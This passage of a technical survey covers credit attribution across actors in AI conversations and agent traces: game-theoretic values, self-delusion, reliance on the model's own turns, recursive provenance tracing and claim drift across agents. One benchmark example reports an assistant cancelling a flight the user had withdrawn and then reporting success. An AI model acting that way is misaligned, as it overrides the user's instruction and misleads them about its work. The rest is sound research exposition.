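𝒢 is the set of G actors, and v(𝒯) is the value when every turn by the actors in 𝒯 is in place. The usual properties now hold for actors, including group versions of symmetry and the null-player property, as *Why Groups Matter* (2024) points out. The calculation also takes much less compute, because a chat with 40 turns by three actors has over a trillion coalitions of turns but only eight coalitions of actors.

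Jullum and colleagues prove that summed and single-unit scores match if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they use the conditional version of the Shapley value, in which one actor's turns carry information about another's. With marginal or fixed references, the first condition is enough.

They tested what happens when these conditions fail, using ten simulated features with correlations from 0 to 0.9, divided into three or five groups. For linear models, the gap between the two scores grew with the correlation between features of different groups. Multiplying features from different groups did not widen it. In another model, with more complicated pairwise interactions, they found a large gap even when the features were independent. That gap is hard to explain as a real difference, because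 pairwise interactions cancel when features are independent. It may be an estimation error, since they approximated each conditional expectation with 1,000 random samples.

Even when an actor's inputs are scored as a single unit, the score depends on what the model learned from them. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features. The groups had the same influence on the outcome, but the features were more alike in some groups than in others. When a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) learned from these data, the group with the least similar features scored on average less than half as much as the group with the most similar ones. Grouping the features afterwards did not correct this imbalance.

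### Owen values for turns within an actor

An analyst may want a score for each actor and also a breakdown by turn. The Owen value provides both. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* describes it as a two-step process: the 2015 paper first gives each group its Shapley value in a game between groups, and then divides that share among the group's members. Equivalently, one averages a turn's marginal contribution over only those orders in which each actor's turns arrive together. For a turn i by actor A, who has c of the turns in a history with m actors, the formula is

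$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{R}\sum_{T}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{|T|!\,(c-|T|-1)!}{c!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr]$$

R runs over sets of other actors, Q_R contains all of their turns, and T runs over sets of A's other turns.

In the flight example with a repeated date, this rules out the two orders in which B comes between A's turns. Of the four that remain, B completes the recommendation in two, A₁ in one and A₂ in one. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for each of A's turns and 1/2 for B. The scores for A's turns now add up to the score A gets as a single unit. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls this the quotient game property and notes that ordinary Shapley values lack it.

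The Owen value assumes that the grouping is given and that other actors are either fully present or fully absent. It also doesn't show how an actor's turns combine. If A splits the date, the Owen values are again 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although deleting one of A's turns would now prevent the recommendation. An analyst can tell these cases apart by also deleting the turns one at a time.

### Myerson values and who can communicate

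The Myerson value starts from a graph of who can communicate with whom. It splits each coalition into connected parts, adds up the values of the parts and computes Shapley values from these totals. So actors with no path between them inside a coalition can't produce anything together.

Suppose a result needs a user and a database, which are linked only through an assistant. The Shapley value gives the user and the database 1/2 each and the assistant nothing. Under the communication rule, actors can combine their contributions only if they are connected, so all three are necessary and the Myerson value gives each of them 1/3. If everyone could communicate directly, the two methods would agree.

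This makes sense for a team whose members must pass messages to one another, but less so for a model that reads the whole history, because such a model can combine the user's turn with the database's record even if the assistant's turns are missing. If the model's forecast never changes with the assistant's turns, a score of 1/3 for the assistant comes from the communication graph and not from what the model relies on.

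*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley, Owen and Myerson values for teams of four to six language-model agents. The methods mostly ranked the agents similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.76 and 1.0 (1 means identical rankings). All three methods treated each agent as a single player, so their agreement doesn't show that summing scores for individual turns would give the same ranking.

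### When to report an interaction separately

For two actors, the interaction is the part of the result that neither produces alone:

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The Shapley value gives half of it to each actor. Little is lost in the rally with the lob and the smash, where the interaction was 0.10 out of a total of 0.60, but in other cases the equal split hides the most important fact about the history:

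| | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Score of each | Loss if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each repeats the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the aim is only to divide a total, as when several parties share a payment, an equal split may be enough. If someone may remove or change one actor based on the scores, the interaction should be reported separately whenever it is large compared with the individual effects.

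Au and colleagues simulated something close to the last row. Two of their three groups were near-copies of each other, with grouped Shapley scores of 4.12 and 4.01, compared with 1.54 for the third group. Retraining the model without one of the copies left its error almost unchanged, while retraining it without the third group raised the error by 1.01. An analyst looking only at the Shapley scores would expect the error to rise more without one of the copies than without the third group.

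With three or more actors, the size of an interaction between two of them can depend on who else is present. The Interaction Index, proposed by Grabisch and Roubens in 1999, averages it over coalitions of the other actors:

$$II_{AB}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{A,B\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{A,B\})-v(T\cup\{A\})-v(T\cup\{B\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n actors. The index measures synergy, so it is zero for two actors whose effects add up, however large those effects are. It should therefore accompany the actors' own scores instead of replacing them.

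Kępczyński and Skibski give an example in which neither summed nor single-unit scores distinguish two actors whose removal has different effects. Suppose turns 1 and 2 add 1 to a forecast only when both are present, and turns 3 and 4 add another 1 under the same condition. An actor who wrote turns 1 and 2 scores 1 by either method, as does an actor who wrote turns 1 and 3. But removing the first actor's turns lowers the forecast by 1, while removing the second actor's turns lowers it by 2.

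Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes a group's members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value that each has just before it leaves. The order of removal doesn't affect the total. In this example it gives 1/2 to the actor who wrote turns 1 and 2, and 1 to the actor who wrote turns 1 and 3. A group's Union score can exceed the value of the whole history, so it is not a share of the prediction. For two actors who repeat each other, as in the last row of the table, the pair's Union score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, although the whole history is worth 1. The method is better suited to ranking groups by the damage their removal would do.

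### Sum, mean, maximum and absolute sum

Analysts who already have scores for individual turns may still want to combine them. Suppose the turns don't interact, so that each actor's sum is also its single-unit score:

| Actor | Scores of the actor's turns | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six turns at +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | One turn at +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
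| C | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | Ten turns at +0.05 and ten at −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The sum correctly gives A more of the prediction than B, but it doesn't show that C's turns had strong, opposite effects. Scoring C's turns as a single unit would also give zero. The absolute sum reflects C's influence but doesn't distinguish it from D's twenty tiny effects, which may be noise in the estimates. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately preserves the direction of the effects, and the scores of the individual turns show whether those totals come from a few strong turns or many weak ones.

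The mean measures influence per turn, so it falls when an actor adds turns that have no influence. This can reverse a ranking, as Au and colleagues show with a simulated outcome that depended equally on three features, two in a group of six and one in a group of two. The larger group's Shapley score was about twice the smaller group's, but dividing by group size would have put the smaller group first. Au and colleagues trace dividing by size to earlier researchers who preferred the smaller of two equally important groups, and argue that its usefulness depends on the question being asked.

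The maximum reflects only an actor's most influential helpful turn. It also tends to favour actors with many turns when the scores are noisy, as it did for the neighbours in crowded traffic scenes.

Unequal lengths cause the same problems when the inputs are words. If a prediction needs all 100 words of A's message and all ten of B's, the summed scores are 100/110 for A and 10/110 for B, although neither message is any use without the other. Dividing by length gives both actors 1/110, but it would also lower A's score if A added 100 irrelevant words. The single-unit scores are 1/2 each, with or without those extra words.

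Summing is still common in practice. *MVP-Shapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose the most valuable player in a basketball game. Its model predicts the winner from every player's statistics. To score a player, the method adds up the Shapley values of that player's statistics with the player's team first in the input, then subtracts the same sum with the team second. Every player has the same number of statistics, so nobody gains from having more inputs. But the method's uniqueness theorem applies to scores for features, and the sum need not equal the player's own Shapley value.

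Sun and colleagues don't treat players as units because online teams form at random and leave little history of different line-ups. Scoring each player as a single unit in the trained model wouldn't require that history, because an analyst can replace all of a player's statistics at once. One of their data sets comes from a three-a-side game, so it has six players and only 64 coalitions.

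## When one of the actors is the model itself

In a chat, the next reply depends partly on what the user wrote and partly on what the model wrote earlier. An explainer can score both kinds of turn in the same way, but only the user's turns can give the model new evidence about the world, because the model wrote its own turns from information it already had. The model's earlier turns may still commit it to a plan or prompt an informative answer from the user.

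### Observing an action and choosing one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. A demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict the game from records that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was in it, but not how the demonstrator knew where the prize was.

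If the model sees the demonstrator choose box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the chosen box. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time, as often as the demonstrator did in the records. If it happens to pick box 1, that choice reveals nothing about the prize:

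$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12$$

Conditioning on an action means treating it as an observation and updating beliefs about its causes. Intervening means setting the action directly, so that it still has its usual effects but no longer reflects its usual causes. Here the prize's location is a hidden common cause, because it determines both the demonstrator's choice and what is in the opened box. A random choice does not depend on the location. A model that chooses at random but still conditions on its choice will predict a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

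Suppose an explainer measures how much the choice of box 1 contributes to the model's belief that the prize is in box 1. If the model conditions on the choice, its belief rises from 0.5 to 1, and the choice scores 0.5. Treating the choice as evidence is justified if the demonstrator made it but mistaken if the model did. The score is the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing who made the choice.

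Such an error can survive repeated evidence against it. Let o be the outcome of an action. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

and they differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose arm 1 is the best, and a model that imitates the demonstrator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That loss should cut the odds of arm 3 being the best, relative to arm 1, to 0.25/0.75, or one third of what they were. But a model that conditions on its own pull also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two factors double the odds,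 so each loss on arm 3 makes arm 3 look better.

In one simulated run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. Another run settled on arm 2, and a third found arm 1. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly arm 1 in all three runs.

### The proposed training and when it is unnecessary

The same problem can occur in language. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A model trained on their text may write the same sentence as a guess, and then treat it in the history as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

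Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a remedy. During training, the model predicts the demonstrator's next action and then takes its own, which enters the history. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point. The training penalises the model for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability, not for the action it took. The model's own actions never depended on the hidden facts, so it learns not to treat these actions as evidence of those facts. It learns to predict outcomes and other people's contributions from what actually happened.

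This requires a demonstrator who can respond throughout training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because the model may open box 2 where the recorded demonstrator opened box 1, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause. If the model observes where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The difference is small when observations reveal most of what was hidden. For example, if a user has pasted the menu into the chat, the assistant's earlier guess about it should hardly affect its predictions.

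The argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict recorded text. Developers train chat models further, and role markers identify the assistant's turns, so it takes experiments to find out whether a chat model gives its own turns too much weight.

### Removing the assistant from real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit from Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the assistant's turns from real chats. They sampled 350 conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, WildChat (200) and ShareLM (150). Four models answered the users' prompts: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model always saw the current prompt and one of five versions of the earlier conversation.

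Another model, GPT-5, compared each answer with the one the same model gave from the full history. It chose a winner or declared a tie on quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The last two columns show for how many of the four models the shorter history was competitive with the full one:

| Version | Earlier user turns | Earlier assistant turns | Competitive on quality | Competitive on topic |
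|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All | All | – | – |
| Summaries | All | One sentence each | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange | Latest only | Latest only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User turns only | All | Placeholders | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | None | None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Competitive" is a generous standard because it includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most 10 percentage points. Even so, leaving out the assistant's turns entirely usually made the results worse. A one-sentence summary of each turn was mostly enough, so the models needed some of the content of those turns but seldom the full text.

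Comparing the full history with the user's turns alone is a leave-one-out test of the assistant. A Shapley value would also require a version that keeps the assistant's turns and removes the user's earlier ones, and none of the five versions does this. The placeholders are also not a neutral reference, because the model received an extra instruction to treat them as past turns and focus on the latest message, and that instruction could have changed the answers.

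The assistant's turns often mattered little, partly because many prompts don't depend on them. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later prompts as new, standalone requests, such as a question about how to call one Python function inside another. A further 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java. A model can often satisfy these by starting again from the user's turns alone. The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving such feedback. On follow-up prompts of both kinds, answers written without the assistant's turns still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

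In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues took the assistant's turns from stored chats with GPT-4 models in WildChat and with GPT, Gemini and Claude models in ShareLM. The four test models were therefore mostly reading other models' words in the assistant role. In a second run, described in an appendix, the history contained each model's own replies instead. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still answered better with the full history, but the other two models did at least as well without their own turns.

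These two models are not necessarily worse at using their own words. The stored replies came from leading commercial models and may have been better than those of an 8-billion-parameter model. The users' prompts also stayed the same in both runs, so in the second run they referred to replies that were no longer there. If a user complains that "the second one" doesn't work, the second item in the new reply may be something else.

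The ratings also depend on what the judge is shown. When given only the user's turns, it rated answers written without the assistant's history higher for all four models. But a judge with only those turns often can't identify what a follow-up refers to, so it may rate an answer highly even if it misses the point of the question.

### When old answers carry errors forward

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications or habits of style that spread from an earlier reply to a later one. In one chat, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a UMAP-specific setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. It wrote a correct version when that code was left out of the context. In another chat, a user asked for a new function to split up Hebrew text, and the model largely reproduced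 an unrelated function from its first reply.

To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged context pollution in 104 replies (14.3%) and in 59 conversations (39.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to an earlier narrative or assumption despite a new instruction. Reused code and repeated false facts were the next most common types.

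They then took the 96 affected replies of these three types and replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 answered again, and the labelling model found no pollution in any of the new replies. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the result is less surprising than it looks, because a model can't carry over code that is no longer in its history. Some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered a second time from the original history, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

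Arithmetic answers can be scored without relying on a judge's opinion. Huang and colleagues used 103 word problems whose facts appear over several turns, so a model may commit to an answer too early. Removing the assistant's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy the models had lost. In some cases, the full history had preserved a detail that the model invented before it had all the facts.

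### Role and authorship

An experimenter can put any text in an assistant turn, so the role attached to a turn doesn't establish who wrote it. In one case, Huang and colleagues inserted unrelated text in assistant turns, and the role marker was enough for GPT-5.2 to apologise for its "earlier replies" and call them garbage.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested separately how a text's role and its author affect a model's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next word fragment. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Each answer appeared as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn or without any role marker. In all three formats, Llama was least uncertain when reading its own answers, and the assistant role lowered its uncertainty further. The base model, which had not been through the later training that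 turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed almost no difference in uncertainty between its own answers and other models'.

When all five models read one another's answers, each was least uncertain about its own, so the pattern cannot be explained by Llama's answers being easier to predict. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters.

Both role and authorship therefore affect how a large chat model continues a conversation. A model may be more certain after its own text simply because it is following a plan, so lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance. Still, replacing a model's words with another model's changes more than their content. The main experiment by Huang and colleagues measures the influence of turns in the assistant role, while their second run is closer to measuring the influence of a model's own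 words.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the text constant and changed the role. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 40% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

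Changing the role in this test also changes where the error appears. A model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but has to continue mid-turn after an error in its own reply. Tsui therefore limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship". The inserted errors also differed from those that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The role marker accounts for a small share of these natural errors, and the models may have been unable to catch the rest.

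The assistant role doesn't always have more influence than the user role. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a position on 56 controversial claims. The models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time when the history contained no opinion, 18% when the user expressed the opposite opinion, and 28% when an invented assistant reply did. But in coding, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 45%, while wrong answers in the five previous assistant turns lowered it by 36%. In spatial reasoning, the two drops were nearly equal, at 39% and 37%.

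### How models respond to their earlier errors

Errors in the assistant's turns do more damage as they accumulate. Nam and colleagues gave three small open models multiple-choice questions after one or more wrong assistant answers. Performance fell by between 10% and 42% after one wrong answer and by between 24% and 62% after five. The experimenters picked the wrong answers at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they were already inclined to make.

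A long run of errors also makes the history longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of errors from the effect of length with a simple task. At each turn, the model looks up the number that belongs to a word and adds it to a running total. The researchers wrote histories of fixed length in which a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

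Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, which suggests that size helped them handle the length, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such decline. Sinha and colleagues found that these models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why.

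Other results suggest that reasoning or checking does not always solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined models that could see a wrong draft and had correctly judged it to be wrong. On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without the draft. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they did without the draft.

In most of these tests, the experimenters wrote or selected the errors. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models write their own histories by answering a series of prepared questions on medicine, finance or law. Most models answered the last question less accurately than when they received it alone. Qwen-2.5-7B's combined score for factual correctness and completeness fell from 19.9% to 17.7%.

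To test whether the content of the model's turns was responsible, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with ones they had checked against evidence, for 100 of the finance questions. The final answers were then more accurate than with either the model's own history or the last question alone. Correct assistant turns can therefore help a great deal.

Chen and colleagues also found that models with better earlier answers tended to give better final ones, with a correlation of 0.36. This is weaker evidence, because a model that knows little about a topic will answer both the early and the late questions badly, which could explain the correlation. The replacement experiment avoids this problem by changing the early answers and keeping the final question the same.

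### What a high score for the model's own turns can mean

A high score shows that the next reply depends on what the model wrote before, but there are several possible reasons. The model may be staying consistent with a legitimate choice, such as the name it gave a character in a story. It may be copying an error. Or it may be using information from the user that its earlier turn merely restated.

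Suppose the target is the probability that the next reply contains a particular name or date:

| What the model's earlier turn contains | Neither | User's turns only | Model's turns only | Both | Model's Shapley value | Loss without the model's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name it chose for a character | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A date it made up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A date the user had given | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

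The chosen name and the invented date have identical scores. Editing the history doesn't separate them either, because a model that repeats whatever it wrote before will follow a new name as readily as a new date. Telling them apart requires checking the content against something outside the history, as Chen and colleagues did with their verified answers. There is nothing to check the name against, and the story would be worse if the model ignored its earlier choice.

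The model's turn repeats a date the user already gave, so it gets half the credit for the user's information. An analyst who sees only the score of 0.5 could wrongly conclude that the prediction relies partly on the model's own ideas. The leave-one-out loss of zero shows that the repeated date is redundant, but the analyst has to trace the model's turn back to its sources to find where the date came from.

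An analyst can also change the date in one turn at a time and see which date appears in the reply. If the reply uses the date from the assistant's turn even when the user's turn has a different one, the model is reading its own restatement, and any mistake in that restatement will carry forward.

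## Influence that passes through another actor's turn

Suppose a user says a flight leaves on 3 May, and the assistant confirms the date, then enters it in a booking form ten turns later. If the model copies the date from its own confirmation, scores computed from the recorded history will credit the assistant more than the user, although the user supplied the date.

Changing the date in one turn at a time shows which turn the model read. To find where the date began, an analyst also has to ask which earlier turns the confirmation depended on when the model wrote it. (Letting the assistant reply afresh to a different date would be another kind of experiment, which measures the user's effect.)

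*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of recording such links and distinguishes several relations between entries. One entry derives from another if its content is transformed from the other's. An entry depends on another if it would have been different without that other entry. An entry supports a claim if it gives good reason to believe the claim. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any claim. The order of two entries in time does not establish any of these relations.

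### How Tokengeist traces a claim

Tang and colleagues developed Tokengeist to follow a claim back through the turns that passed it on. These are the main turns in their airline conversation, which ends with the assistant's promise of a refund:

| Turn | Actor | What the turn contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Customer | A user ID, which the assistant uses to look up the booking |
| 9 | Lookup tool | A record with an insurance field |
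| 23 | Customer | A health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | Assistant | A ruling that the customer is eligible, based on turns 9 and 23 |
| 27 | Cancellation tool | Confirmation that the booking is cancelled |
| 28 | Assistant | The promise that insurance will refund the full cost |

Tokengeist starts from a chosen passage, here the promise in turn 28, and works backwards:

1. It splits all earlier turns into sentences and scores each sentence for its influence on the passage.
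2. It gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and selects the top three turns.
3. If a selected turn comes from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there, because the text came from outside the model.
4. If it is a tool's result, the trace moves to the assistant turn that called the tool, and then looks for the sources of the call's arguments.
5. If it is an assistant turn, the procedure starts again with that turn as the passage to explain and only the turns before it as possible sources.

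The trace goes back at most eight steps. Tokengeist then keeps a link only if its score is at least 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn. In the resulting graph, several paths can lead to one turn.

Any method that scores sentences can supply the first step. The simplest one uses attention weights, which determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word fragment. Let Ā_{ij} be the weight from fragment i of the passage y to fragment j of the history, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads. The scores for a sentence s and a turn T_k are

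$$a_s=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i\in y}\sum_{j\in s}\bar A_{ij},\qquad \hat a_k=\max_{s\in T_k}a_s$$

The inner sum covers every fragment in the sentence, so a long sentence can outscore a short one that received more attention per word.

Tang and colleagues use the term "flat attribution" for a single round of scoring over the whole history. In the airline conversation, flat attribution gave the highest score to turn 27, which contains nothing about insurance, and missed turns 3 and 23. The recursive trace went through the ruling in turn 24 to the customer's health reason and the insurance record, and then from that record to the user ID.

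Counting endpoints would be a poor way to divide the credit between actors. The trace ends at two turns by the customer, but the lookup tool supplied the fact that the customer had insurance, and the user ID only determined which record the tool returned. Tokengeist always continues past a tool's result to the call that produced it, so a tool can never be an endpoint, even when it is the only source of a fact.

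Recursion can also pick up irrelevant sources. After the first step, Tokengeist explains the whole of an assistant turn, not only the part that the later turn used. If turn 24 had also mentioned a departure date, the source of that date could have appeared in the trace of the refund promise. The graph also doesn't show how much each source contributed. Multiplying scores along a path would not reliably measure a source's share, because the scores are not on the same scale in different parts of the graph, as Tang and colleagues point out.

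### Flat and recursive tracing compared

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which contains 3,970 passages from 685 conversations with assistants that use tools. Each passage has a reference graph of the turns it came from. The 109 conversations from ConFETTI average 16.8 turns, and the longest path from a passage to a source averages 3.6 steps. The other 576 conversations, from TauBench, average 27.3 turns, and the longest path averages 6.9 steps.

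They set aside some conversations for choosing settings and tested on the remaining 3,592 passages, using four open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Source recall is the share of endpoints in the reference graph that a method reaches. Edge F1 is an accuracy score for the links between turns, which falls when a method misses links or adds false ones. The table shows results for the attention scores above, averaged over the four models:

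| Measure | Data | Flat | Flat with tool links | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall (%) | ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall (%) | TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Edge F1 (%) | ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1 (%) | TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |

The column "flat with tool links" is a control that adds the fixed link from each tool's result to its call but leaves out the recursion. These links account for over half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. They hardly improve source recall on TauBench, so almost all of the source recall gain there comes from recursion.

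In another control, the researchers replaced attention with a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, computed without the attributing model. Recursion still raised source recall by 22.2 percentage points on ConFETTI, to 80.7%, and by 36.7 points on TauBench, to 76.5%. Edge F1 reached only 37.4% and 14.7%, so finding the right intermediate turns depends more on the quality of the scores than finding the sources does. High source recall therefore shows that a method can find most of the places where information began, but not that it measures what any model relied on.

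The last control used ContextCite, which hides random sets of sentences and estimates how much each sentence changes the probability of the passage. With recursion, its edge F1 rose from 38.1% to 65.8% on ConFETTI and from 17.1% to 48.6% on TauBench. So recursion does not only help attention-based scores. But the benefit depends on reasonable initial scores. On TauBench, AttnTrace, a weaker method, improved only from 11.8% to 20.8%.

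Tang and colleagues call flat attribution's failure to reach original sources "provenance collapse." When an assistant turn already contains a source's content, the model has little need to attend to the source itself as it writes the final passage. A low score for the source may correctly describe what the model read, but an analyst makes an error by using it to decide where the information came from.

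Early sources are also further away, and language models often use distant text less well. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of links, the researchers grouped sources by the number of links and the number of turns between them and the passage. On TauBench, flat attribution found 59.1% of sources that were one link and at most four turns away. It found 21.0% of sources that were equally close but two or three links away, which supports their account. But it also found only 18.6% of sources that were one link and at least ten turns away. Distance therefore seems to matter about as much as the number of links. Recursion helps with both, and found 66.7% of the close sources that were two or three links away and 92.8% of the distant sources that were one link away.

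Recursive tracing can also locate the source of a mistake. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The reference graph for that report leads back to the user's original request and omits the correction. On passages with this and similar errors, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the misleading source from 0.155 to 0.657. The graph doesn't show that the original request was wrong or that the user was to blame.

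### Attributing with a different model

Most of these tests used one model to trace text that another had generated. In TauBench, for example, GPT-4.1 generated the assistant's turns, while the attention weights came from Llama, Qwen and other open models. This lets researchers study closed systems, but the weights only describe how the model doing the tracing processes the conversation.

For a matched comparison, Tang and colleagues had Llama and Qwen rewrite the assistant's turns in all the ConFETTI conversations and 129 from TauBench. The user's turns and tool results stayed as recorded, so each new tool call had to be equivalent to the original. They kept a passage only if the model had successfully rewritten every assistant turn on the path. Recursion again helped, raising Llama's edge F1 from 52.5% to 83.0% on ConFETTI and from 32.1% to 58.7% on TauBench. These scores are higher than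 those in the main test, but the selection favoured short paths, so they do not show how much matching the models improves attribution.

A smaller check suggests that the attention weights depend heavily on the system prompt. For 36 turns that Llama had written itself, the weights computed afterwards were nearly identical to those from when it wrote the text. When the researchers left out the system prompt, the three highest-scoring turns were the same in at most 8.3% of cases. An analyst who doesn't have a closed agent's system prompt may therefore misjudge what the agent read, even with an identical model.

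### Who drew the reference graphs

Language models also produced the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the passages, then it and three other GPT models each drew a graph for every passage. The final graph was usually one where at least two models agreed on the relevant turns. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95, some with minor problems. One researcher chose between the candidate graphs for 52 difficult passages, but no human drew a graph from scratch. The other three models had the same instructions and agreed closely, perhaps partly because they made the same mistakes.

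Their instructions also included Tokengeist's rule that a tool's result depends only on the call that produced it, so a method that follows this rule gets those links right by definition. Deep paths in these conversations almost always run through tool calls, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The benchmark contains no transcripts of several software agents working together, and the researchers did not test attribution with large models.

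### Actors who change what they pass on

Transcripts with several agents pose a further problem, because an agent may alter a claim when passing it on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five small open models. Each model saw only the previous model's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the starting claims, and the models received no new evidence.

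In a chain of five different models, 93.5% of the claims kept their meaning after the first model, but only 31.3% did after the fifth. By then, 28.9% had gained information and 20.7% contradicted the original. When the same model filled all five places, the share that kept their meaning fell from 74.7% to 62.7%. The order of the different models was fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the larger change came from particular models or from their positions.

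When a detail passes through several agents' turns, an analyst should compare the content of each turn and attribute the detail to the one where it first appears. Attributing everything to the start of the chain would credit the first speaker with details that a later agent invented. Suppose agent A reports that a film won an award, agent B adds the year, and agent C repeats both. Even if the final answer copies both from C, the claim about the award came from A and the year from B.

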